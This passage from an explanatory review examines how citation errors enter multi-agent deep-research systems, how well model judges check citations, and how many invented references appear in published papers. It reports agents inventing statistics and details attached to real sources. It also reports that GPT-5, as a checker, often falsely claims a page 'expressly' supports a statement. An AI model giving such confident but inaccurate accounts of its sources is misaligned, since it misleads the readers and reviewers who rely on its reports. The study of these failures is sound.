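When a number comes from a table, the copied passage should also include the caption and labels. With Anthropic's Citations, a developer can supply each row and its headings as a separate block, so that a citation points to that row. Citations cannot cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-4o converted the guidelines' tables and figures to text before the test, so the program checked quotations from them against a transcription. If GPT-4o had misread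 a digit, a quotation of the wrong number would have passed. A person should check any important number against the original table.

Texts written from selected passages were rated as fluent as the others or slightly more so, though the answers were rated slightly less helpful (4.5 out of 5, down from 4.7). The quotations can sit behind numbered markers or in a separate file so that they don't interrupt the prose. Incompleteness is a more serious risk than stiff prose, because a finding that nobody selected can't appear in the text. After drafting, a writer can reread each source's abstract and main results and look for anything important that the selected passages miss.

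## Finding the step at which an error entered

A quotation kept beside a claim helps only if each step of a research system passes it on. An unsupported sentence in a report may come from the agent that searched, the one that took notes or the one that wrote the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three open-source systems to the agents that made them. In the most accurate system, 85% of the errors began with the last agent, although it made far fewer mistakes than the agent that supplied its notes.

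### How losses add up

In Nvidia's AI-Q, a search service responds to each query with extracts from three web pages and a short answer that combines them. An agent called the researcher turns these into notes with citations, and the orchestrator assembles the report from the notes. A claim or its citation can be lost at each handover.

If four steps each keep 95% of claims intact, and losses at one step don't depend on losses at the others, about 81% of claims (0.95⁴) reach the report intact. At 90% per step, about 66% do.

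Real losses don't follow this rule closely. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to documents such as ledgers and recipes. The second edit in each pair was meant to undo the first, so a perfect model would have restored the original every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after one pair. Ten pairs at that rate would leave 72%, but the measured score was 80.9%. The rule also predicts too much loss for the other 18 models.

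The average loss probably slows down because some documents and edits are much harder than others, and the documents most easily damaged fail early. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from rare failures that lowered the score by at least 10 points at once. Most of Gemini's runs (62%) never had one. Few documents are therefore close to the average of 81%, and the same may be true of research reports. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

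### Testing an agent against its own inputs

Comparing a finished report with its cited pages can reveal an unsupported claim but not which agent introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's output only with the text that agent received. They assume this text is correct, so an agent that repeats a claim an earlier agent made up passes the check.

For each sentence that needs a citation, a model judge, GPT-5 mini, works through these tests:

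1. It copies out the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside any of those passages that have no citation. If the rest are no longer enough, the error is "uncited input reliance".
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is "uncited output".
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also has. If these are not enough, the error is "insufficient citations".

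The first failed test decides the label, so a sentence with both an invented detail and a missing citation counts only as a hallucination. These examples are from AI-Q:

| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator added details about a Japanese food safety study that its inputs did not contain. |
| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator explained how to see which data a financial model focuses on, using a note that had no citation. |
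| Uncited output | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most major holdings. The orchestrator kept the claim and dropped the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | The researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents. |

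Extracts copied word for word need only one test, which is whether the full page supports the extract when read in context.

To validate the method, two people labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The method chose the same label as the people in 76% of cases, though with only 50 sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. The two people agreed with each other well but not perfectly (kappa 0.71), so some of the mismatches are probably hard cases. The human labels don't cover the other two systems.

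### Which agents made mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on that benchmark. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| What the agent does | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
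| Copies extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarises one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarises several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Plans the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Writes research notes (researcher) | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafts the report (reporter) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembles the final report (orchestrator) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, though TrajectoryKit's summaries were the weakest. Errors seem to enter mainly when agents combine several sources, but the agents also ran on different models. AI-Q's researcher used a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, while its orchestrator used GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used another small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout. A fair test would run the same model in every role, which Hirsch and colleagues leave to future work.

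The researchers' error rates aren't directly comparable either. AI-Q's notes have citations for individual sentences, so each sentence can have the wrong ones. The other two systems' notes don't, and Hirsch and colleagues credited each sentence with every source listed for the note or found by the researcher, which leaves little room for citation errors. Still, 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher were hallucinations, or more than half of all the sentences sampled from its notes.

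These figures also allow a second test of the multiplication rule. AI-Q's search answers, notes and final reports were correct 38.0%, 29.2% and 69.1% of the time, which multiply to about 8%, but citation recall in its final reports was 58.7%. For MS-Agent, the rule predicts 17% over the four steps from page summary to final report, and the measured recall was 28.5%. One reason recall was higher than predicted is that a later agent doesn't have to use everything it receives. AI-Q's orchestrator gets the original extracts along with the notes, so it can write a correct sentence despite a bad note.

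### One sentence traced back

To find where an error in a report began, Hirsch and colleagues test the orchestrator first and work backwards. If an agent passes, they test the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and they stop at the first agent that fails.

One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to put tracking data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases. It cited three real articles on the subject. The trace went like this:

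1. **The report.** The cited articles don't mention the plan, so the sentence lacks support.
2. **The orchestrator.** The researcher's notes stated the plan and cited articles for it. The orchestrator passes.
3. **The researcher.** The search service's answer had stated the plan, and the researcher attached the addresses that came with it. The researcher passes.
4. **The search answer.** None of the pages it summarised contain the plan. The error began here.

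Few errors were traced back to a search answer. The published shares imply that only one of about 236 errors in AI-Q's final reports began there. The researcher was the source of 14.8% and the orchestrator of 84.7%. The orchestrator was also the source of 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent's reports and all of the errors in TrajectoryKit's.

The consequences of these errors differ greatly. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors, which may leave a true claim without adequate references. In contrast, 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes by their identification codes, which mean nothing to a reader. A program could fix this by replacing each code with the addresses stored in the note.

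### What it means for an error to begin somewhere

The AI-Q researcher got 70.8% of its sentences wrong but caused only 14.8% of the final errors, partly because many of its sentences never reached the report. Also, if the researcher writes a claim without a citation and the orchestrator uses it, the method counts the error against the orchestrator, which should have left the claim out.

The trace runs backwards and stops at the first failure it finds, so it also misses any earlier mistake behind the same sentence. It stops at the orchestrator even when the judge has failed the orchestrator wrongly. The judge's labels match human labels only 76% of the time, so this could noticeably inflate the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator.

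*AgentHallu* (2026) defines the responsible step differently, as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. This could attribute some of the errors to earlier agents. Both definitions are useful to developers, since the earliest faulty step shows where an error arose and the last one shows where the system could still have stopped it.

Early errors can spread without being the main source of errors in the final report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the visible research steps of six systems, five of them commercial. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the process. This figure covers only errors that led to others, whereas Hirsch and colleagues count all unsupported sentences in the final report, so the two results are compatible. Zhan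 and colleagues also found that at most 1.8% of any system's planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination, even though they had chosen tasks that tend to cause hallucinations.

### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes separately on 50 tasks. The first removed the text of the researcher's notes and gave the orchestrator only the extracts that normally follow it. The second added an instruction not to use uncited information.

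| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points without lowering the quality score, but the recall averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could easily be due to chance. All versions answered the same questions, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether the gains are real, but the paper doesn't report one. Recall also varies with the choice of tasks. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 tasks and 64.5% on all 50.

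The evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behaviour is better. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have made up a larger share. The orchestrator may have started adding incomplete citations where it used to add none.

### Experiments on repeated rewriting

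A few handovers can damage a claim, and longer chains can damage it further. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 100 rounds, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

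The number 50,000 appears in every version printed in the paper, but its currency and meaning change, so searching for the number would not have caught any of these errors.

Texts changed much more slowly through French than through Thai. When each round went through at least two other languages, only 5% to 8% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains often cause more distortion, but their results are mixed. Alternating two models in the Thai chain gave a result between those of the two models alone, and adding a third model to a longer chain slowed the loss.

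Stricter instructions helped, as did a lower temperature setting, which makes the choice of words less random. With almost no randomness, the French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised.

The rates don't apply to deep research, because the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and translated texts instead of condensing several sources. A research system also has only a handful of handovers, compared with 100 in the experiment. But the experiment shows that a fluent text can drift far from the original when no step refers back to it. Belem and colleagues saw a similar drift in stated certainty when models repeatedly paraphrased X-ray reports.

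An earlier experiment with people separates the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of shortening. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, started with 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters. One person shortened an abstract to 1,000 characters, the next shortened that version to 500, and so on down to 64. Other people summarised the original abstract directly to each of these lengths. Any extra distortion in the chains must therefore come from summarising someone else's summary.

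The chains distorted the conclusions most. Direct summaries stated the conclusion correctly more often. The gap was over 15 percentage points according to the paper's detailed results and about 25 according to its introduction. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This distinction became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the study.

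A fact that had survived so far became less likely to survive each further step. This result and that of Laban and colleagues both conflict with a constant loss rate, but losses sped up here and slowed down in theirs. The difference makes sense because the people had to halve the text each time and the models did not.

Summaries based on the best version from the previous step preserved most kinds of facts about as well as direct summaries, or better. They were worse at preserving the conclusion and the general description of the treatment, which a research synthesis most needs.

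Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also compared extracts with paraphrases by pairing summaries that preserved similar amounts of information but kept different shares of the original's key terms. The summaries with more of these terms lost less information in later steps, but not in the first ones. This is only indirect evidence for exact quotation, since participants couldn't copy and paste, and the "extracts" were texts that happened to keep more key terms. Participants also had no citations to pass on and couldn't look anything up in the original. The low error rates for copied extracts in AI-Q and MS-Agent are more relevant to language models.

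### Building and inspecting a system

The most useful precaution is to write each summary from the source instead of from an earlier summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this with six models that had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record. Rules an agent has discovered differ from findings in a paper, but the result agrees with the experiment on medical abstracts.

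Passing on the full sources at every step also causes errors, because models make more mistakes when they have more text to handle. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates this effect from the harm done by relying on a summary. Its "handoff tax" is the extra failure when an agent starts from a summary, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter text. A summary is worth using only if that benefit is greater than the handoff tax.

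Exact extracts, with enough text around them, are a reasonable compromise. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model either 400 or 1,500 characters of each retrieved source. With the longer extracts, the share of cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58%, and most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. Unlike the change Onweller and colleagues tested, this one showed the model more of each source without adding searches. Repairing the text afterwards also raised support, but it removed citations to relevant papers, so it did not improve a score that combined support with coverage.

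For a developer, these results suggest a few rules:

- Condense one document at a time, and keep the exact extracts with the notes all the way to the final writer.
- Give each extract an identifier when the system retrieves it. Let a program turn the identifiers into references at the end, and have it stop if any remain unresolved.
- Reject notes without citations before they reach the writer, instead of relying on an instruction to ignore them.
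- Save the retrieved pages and every agent's inputs and outputs. A page may change or disappear before anyone checks it.
- Measure the final report as well as each agent. Fixing the agent with the most errors may do little if few of them reach the report.

An inspector should start with an unsupported sentence in the report and trace it back through the saved text, continuing past the first faulty agent because an earlier one may also have made a mistake. Vague wording needs particular care. In one AI-Q run, the researcher invented a set of commands for scheduling cloud servers, and the orchestrator reduced them to a general remark about "managed capabilities", which looked more cautious but rested on the same invention.

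Someone inspecting a commercial product can follow only the steps that the provider displays. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the research process from web pages, and Grok did not show its planning. A user can still compare a sentence with the page it cites, but may be unable to tell which step produced an error.

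## How far automatic checkers can be trusted

A program can match quotations and look up references, but checking whether a source supports a claim takes judgment. Language models used for this are good at catching sources that have nothing to do with the claim. They are worse at catching sources that are on the right subject but don't fully support the claim, and they also reject many sound citations. They can reduce how much a person has to read, but a person still has to check some of their results.

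### Nine kinds of error

*How Are Citations Wrong?* tests models on VeriCite, a set of 1,453 citations, each paired with the relevant passage from the cited paper. Of these citations, 504 are correct and 949 contain one of nine kinds of error. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose a label for each citation.

The table gives their F1 scores (precision and recall combined) out of 100. In the examples, the source reports side effects in 30% of 200 adults on the invented migraine drug.

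| Label | Example | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Citing the trial for the drug's price | 99 | 97 | 92–99 |
| Correct | "30% of 200 adults had side effects." | 82 | 78 | 78–86 |
| Numeric error | "36% had side effects." | 86 | 79 | 73–87 |
| Opposite | "The drug had no side effects." | 73 | 62 | 62–75 |
| Tortured phrase | "Head torment" for "migraine" | 82 | 45 | 26–82 |
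| Entity error | "30% of 200 children had side effects." | 55 | 47 | 39–55 |
| Over-generalization | "30% of people on migraine drugs have side effects." | 53 | 30 | 28–53 |
| Over-specific | "30% of the women had side effects." | 35 | 17 | 17–52 |
| Partial evidence | "30% had side effects, and most soon recovered." | 28 | 19 | 19–43 |

The ninth kind of error, "other", has only 18 examples, and almost every model scored zero on it. When all ten labels counted equally, Qwen-3.5 had the highest average score at 60, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 59. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 47.

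All these scores are for models using extended reasoning, which means they work through the problem in writing before they answer. Seven of the models can also answer without it, and reasoning raised their average score by 13 points. The biggest gains were on claims that were too broad or too narrow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only one that scored lower with reasoning, with 47 with it and 49 without.

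The paper also merges the nine error labels into one to measure how well the models separate correct citations from incorrect ones. It reports averages of 92 to 97 for this easier task, with a gain of only 1.4 points from reasoning. These averages conflict with the table. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so the score for "correct" should stay at 86 or below, as in the table. Even a perfect score for "incorrect" would then bring the average to at most 93. The table's scores fit the paper's averages across all ten labels, so the mistake is probably in the merged scores. The table implies that the models judged 80% to 92% of the citations correctly.

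Some of the models' apparent mistakes are disagreements about standards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that one dataset had 278 more annotations than another, then accepted a sentence that gave the difference as 300, as many readers would. Qwen-3.6-Plus detected "device learning" where the source had "machine learning", but dismissed it as a typo. A developer who wants such slips reported has to say so in the prompt.

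VeriCite probably makes checking look easier than it is, because people deliberately introduced its errors into sound sentences. The models also received the relevant passage, so they didn't have to find it. The easiest category, "no evidence", makes up 45% of VeriCite's errors. The closest equivalent in a set of natural errors from biomedical papers, a source with nothing relevant to the claim, made up 18%.

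### The right case but the wrong page

American lawyers often cite the exact page of a court decision, which makes it possible to test whether an automatic checker uses the cited text or only matches its subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, replaced some with a citation to a different case, and changed only the page number in others. The models then received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page.

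The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one example, the citing text quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that the page doesn't contain. About two-thirds of GPT-5's explanations for the errors it missed similarly claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the statement, so a checker's confident explanation is not evidence that the citation is correct.

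An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed an error and the citing text contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

Verma then used a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for any quoted words on the page, to reject pages that were merely on the same topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it did. The table shows the results for court opinions.

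| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 12% | 78% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |

Every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. These false alarms rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.6 and tripled for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

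The true detection rates may be a little higher, since a page chosen at random from the same case may support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time in a small sample.

A judge that doesn't read the source is at a greater disadvantage. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 45 planted citation errors in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine learning papers. In astrophysics, a system that retrieves and reads the cited papers found 47% of the errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Three single models together found 17% in astrophysics but 47% in machine learning. Part of this gap arose because more of the machine learning errors were obvious to anyone who knew the field. Adjusting for that lowers the 47% only to 40%, so the models may also know the machine learning literature better.

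### Errors that authors made themselves

Natural errors are hard even for people to judge. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), five life science students labelled 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited papers. They marked 39% as wrong, but that includes 14% where the only problem was that a reader couldn't tell what the paper was cited for. Even after practice, agreement between the students was low (kappa 0.31). GPT-4 recognised 90% of the accurate citations but very few of the inaccurate ones.

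*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a later study by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, compared two ways of using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model found 55 of 220 errors when given the whole cited paper, and 113 when given the five sentences that a search program had picked as most relevant. Accuracy was 69% both times, so the 58 extra errors it found must have come with about as many extra false alarms.

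An accuracy of 69% is also only slightly better than the roughly 63% a checker would have scored by approving everything, if the test set resembled the full collection. On the same assumption, the version with the search step wrongly flagged about a fifth of the sound citations. It also flagged 34% of 2,898 other citations, which the researchers take as confirming that errors are common. But because it misses half of the errors and flags a fifth of the sound citations, the 34% can't be used as an error rate without a correction.

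Newer models still struggle with these citations. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, tested GPT-5.6-terra on part of the same collection. Given the passages that the students had marked, the model was right 72% of the time if "partially supported" counted as support, but only 32% if it counted as insufficient information. On another test set, with clearer contradictions, its accuracy by the first rule was 91%. On 100 citations, accuracy fell from 72% or 73% to between 59% and 64% when the model had to rely on the top three passages from the system's own search instead of being given the right ones.

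Some of the apparent failures may be labelling errors, since the students agreed so little. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, got much better agreement (kappa 0.75) from three experts who labelled 1,444 natural citations in information science. They argue that checkers make mistakes because a citing sentence usually contains more than the cited claim. For example, a paper might say, "Since Marsh and Oduya found side effects in 30% of patients, we monitored our volunteers daily." A checker that searches the trial report for daily monitoring will find nothing and may reject a sound citation.

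Their system first rewrites the sentence as "The study found side effects in 30% of patients", then looks for evidence. This raised F1 scores for all 18 classifiers they tried, by 10% to 12% on average. Some of that gain came from a better search method they introduced at the same time. In their experiments, the quality of the evidence mattered much more than the wording of the claim.

### Whether a more expensive judge helps

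*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Cited but Not Verified*, tests whether checking citations requires one of the most capable models. The researchers planted errors in a long report on 25 topics, then had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources, once for relevance and once for factual support. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

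Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest model, had the highest F1 score for relevance (91). Scores for factual support ranged from 65 to 75, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The judges rejected at least 86% of the claims with each type of planted error. Their main fault was rejecting citations that did support the claim, which happened 18% to 47% of the time. Verma's judges, however, often accepted wrong pages. The planted errors are probably easier to catch because many contradict the source outright, while a wrong page from the right case usually lacks the statement.

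The answer key may be too strict. Six models, two of which were also among the eight being tested, gave the initial verdicts, and a human reviewer then checked every one. Only 18% of the pairs passed on factual support, although about 40% of the claims contained no planted error. Either many of the report's original citations were poor, or the reviewer left some of the models' overly strict verdicts uncorrected.

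*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that a specialised model and a leading general one both scored about 73% to 74% on 495 claims, but the general one cost 187 times as much. The paper's first author runs a company that sells claim verification.

Two checkers with equal scores can flag different citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on the same machine-written answers. The checkers flagged between 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. In pairwise comparisons of three of them, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged. Much of the 18% was false alarms, because the checker that produced it, the strictest of the five, recognised only a quarter of the supported claims in a test with human labels.

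Goo and colleagues also warn that giving the checker only the beginning of a source makes the apparent error rate several times higher. That makes it more likely that a reading limit lowered some of the scores in *Cited but Not Verified*.

People also disagree with each other, so no judge can match everyone. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys marked 341 pass-or-fail criteria for legal answers. Each agreed with the majority 83% of the time on average, which implies that one of them dissented on about half of the criteria. Three model judges matched the majority at least as well as the attorneys did, though the criteria covered more than citations.

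### When most flags are false

The value of a flag depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of citations that are wrong, r the share of wrong citations that the checker catches, and f the share of sound citations that it flags, then

share of flags that are true = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of accurate citations. Baethge and Jergas put the error rate in medical journals at about 17%, so 1,000 citations would contain about 170 errors. The checker would catch 136 of them and flag 83 of the 830 accurate citations, so about 62% of its flags (136 of 219) would mark real errors.

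The same checker does better or worse on other texts:

| Text | Citations that are wrong | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are true | Errors among approved citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles, major errors only | 8% | 64 | 92 | 41% | 2% |
| Medical articles, all errors | 17% | 136 | 83 | 62% | 4% |
| A machine-written report with many errors | 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 13% |

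In the bad report, the checker's flags are reliable, but a reader who corrects every flagged claim and trusts the approved ones would still leave 80 errors per 1,000 citations.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was estimated to catch half of the natural errors and flag a fifth of the sound citations. A checker with those rates would do much worse. If 17% of citations were wrong, only about a third of its flags would be correct. Verma's stricter prompt can also lower the share of correct flags. If 17% of citations had the wrong page, that share would fall from 50% to 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rise slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from 65% to 67%.

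Fabricated references are so rare in published papers that even a checker with a very low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. A large audit of biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. A checker that caught every one but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the real references would raise about 97,100 false alarms, and only 4% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than one real reference in 24,000.

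*HALLMARK* finds the same problem with existing reference checkers. If 2% of references were false, at most about 16% of those flagged by the best independent checker would actually be false. Giving a model access to databases can make this worse. With that access, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to treat a missing entry in one database as proof of fabrication.

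Checking in two stages worked better. A program with fixed rules settled the clear cases, and a model checked only the uncertain ones. The best version caught 99% of the fake references but also flagged 4% of the real ones. If 2% of references were fake, about a third of its flags would be correct. The same team designed the program and the test, so it may do worse on other references.

### Who should check what

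These results support a fairly clear division of the work:

- **Programs should check everything that has an exact answer.** They can look up references, open links, search for quotations and recalculate percentages for every citation.
- **A model judge should compare every claim with its source.** It needs the full text or well-chosen passages, and it should copy out the words that support the claim so that a program can confirm they exist.
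- **A person should read every flag,** along with every claim that the report's conclusions depend on, whatever the judge decided.
- **A person should also check a random sample of the approved claims.** Nothing else reveals what the judge missed.

The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a checker needs about

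n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the error rate is 17%, estimating it with 95% confidence takes a random sample of 55 claims for a margin of 10 percentage points, 217 for 5 points and 603 for 3 points. Short reports need fewer because the sample covers much of the text. For a report with 100 claims, 69 are enough for a margin of 5 points. If a random sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

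In the example with 1,000 medical citations, a person would read the 219 flagged citations and perhaps 100 of the 781 approved ones. Finding 4 errors among those 100 would suggest that the judge missed about 31 in total. The 95% range is wide, from about 9 to 78, but still shows whether the judge catches most errors. The sample has to be random because one misread source can cause several errors in the same paragraph.

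A developer who runs the same system every day can also set the judge's threshold to catch a chosen share of errors. Goo and colleagues do this by having the judge score citations that people have already found to be unsupported. With 200 of these citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 181st lowest score, and the system flags every citation that scores at or below it. On new errors of the same kind, this catches about the chosen share. But when they set the threshold on easy errors, it caught only 37% of the harder ones. The 200 errors should therefore come from the developer's own reports. If 17% of the citations in those reports are unsupported, finding 200 would take about 1,200 hand checks.

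A claim that an automatic checker fails to confirm may still be true and correctly cited, because the failure often reflects the limits of the tool. Mocan and colleagues could get the full text for only 58% of 992 references, and for only 35% of those in biomedicine. Of the 421 they couldn't get, 231 had no free copy, 77 lacked an identifier, and 113 had a free copy that their program missed. About 7% of the files the program downloaded were the wrong paper. The number checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also left most sound numbers uncertified.

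A useful checker reports "the source contradicts this", "the source doesn't contain this" and "the source was unavailable" as separate results. Only the first two are grounds for suspecting an error, and even then a person should read the source before changing the text or accusing an author. Goo and colleagues' system first looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim. If it finds none, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence in place.

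## Auditing and correcting the published literature

Researchers have also run reference checkers over published papers to count invented references. In most audits of papers from 2025, between 0.2% and 4% of papers cited at least one nonexistent work. Estimates of the number of such references differ far more, because the two largest audits count different things. Journals, conferences and arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now screen for these references and can reject a paper or suspend its authors.

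### Measuring the excess

When a program can't find a cited work, the work may not exist or may just be hard to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measure what share of references had no match before language models came into use, and count any later increase as hallucinated. This lets them estimate how common hallucinated references are without judging each one. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who devised the scoring formula for references.)

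They applied this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers:

1. A program extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It finds 95.1% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini removes references that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The model extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and a second search brings the unmatched share down to 1.54%.
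4. The program looks up the rest in Google Scholar. It accepts a reference if Google Scholar has a clear match or if several papers cite the same title.

If 0.50% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.77% have none now, the excess is 0.27 percentage points, or 2,700 references in a million. Zhao and colleagues estimate the excess with a regression, but the idea is the same. The table gives their results for August 2025.

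| Collection | Contents | References checked, all years | Share hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

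The researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result. Most of these references are therefore in journals, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) implies that most are in preprints.

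Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and in one respect it clearly is, because the last step accepts any title that several papers cite. The phantom Williamson paper, with 43 citations in Google Scholar, would probably pass as real. But the method also attributes every other change since 2022 to language models. If authors now cite more new preprints that the databases haven't indexed yet, those references add to the excess.

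The timing and distribution of the increase suggest that language models are the main cause. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. It was also higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44). That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

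### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

The invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had none rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central had the same pattern, with increases of 1.4 and 0.02 points. On SSRN, however, papers with mostly unmatched references also became more common, with their share rising by 2 points.

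To find out who cites invented works, Zhao and colleagues needed a way to separate them from ordinary failures to match. They gave each unmatched reference a probability *p* of being hallucinated and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being an ordinary failure. In the example with 0.50% and 0.77%, *p* would be 0.27/0.77, or about 0.35. They then fitted the equation

y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

where y is a trait such as the number of papers the last author had published by 2022, α is a constant, γ and δ allow for differences between fields and dates, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Matched references have *p* = *q* = 0. Before language models, every unmatched reference was an ordinary failure, so the early years identify θ. The coefficient β is then the difference associated with hallucinated references.

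By this estimate, last authors on arXiv papers that cited invented works had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Small teams and single authors also cited invented works more often. By 2025, the last authors who cited invented works had largely caught up in output, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that language models let inexperienced authors produce papers quickly. That may be so, but early-career researchers' output tends to grow faster anyway.

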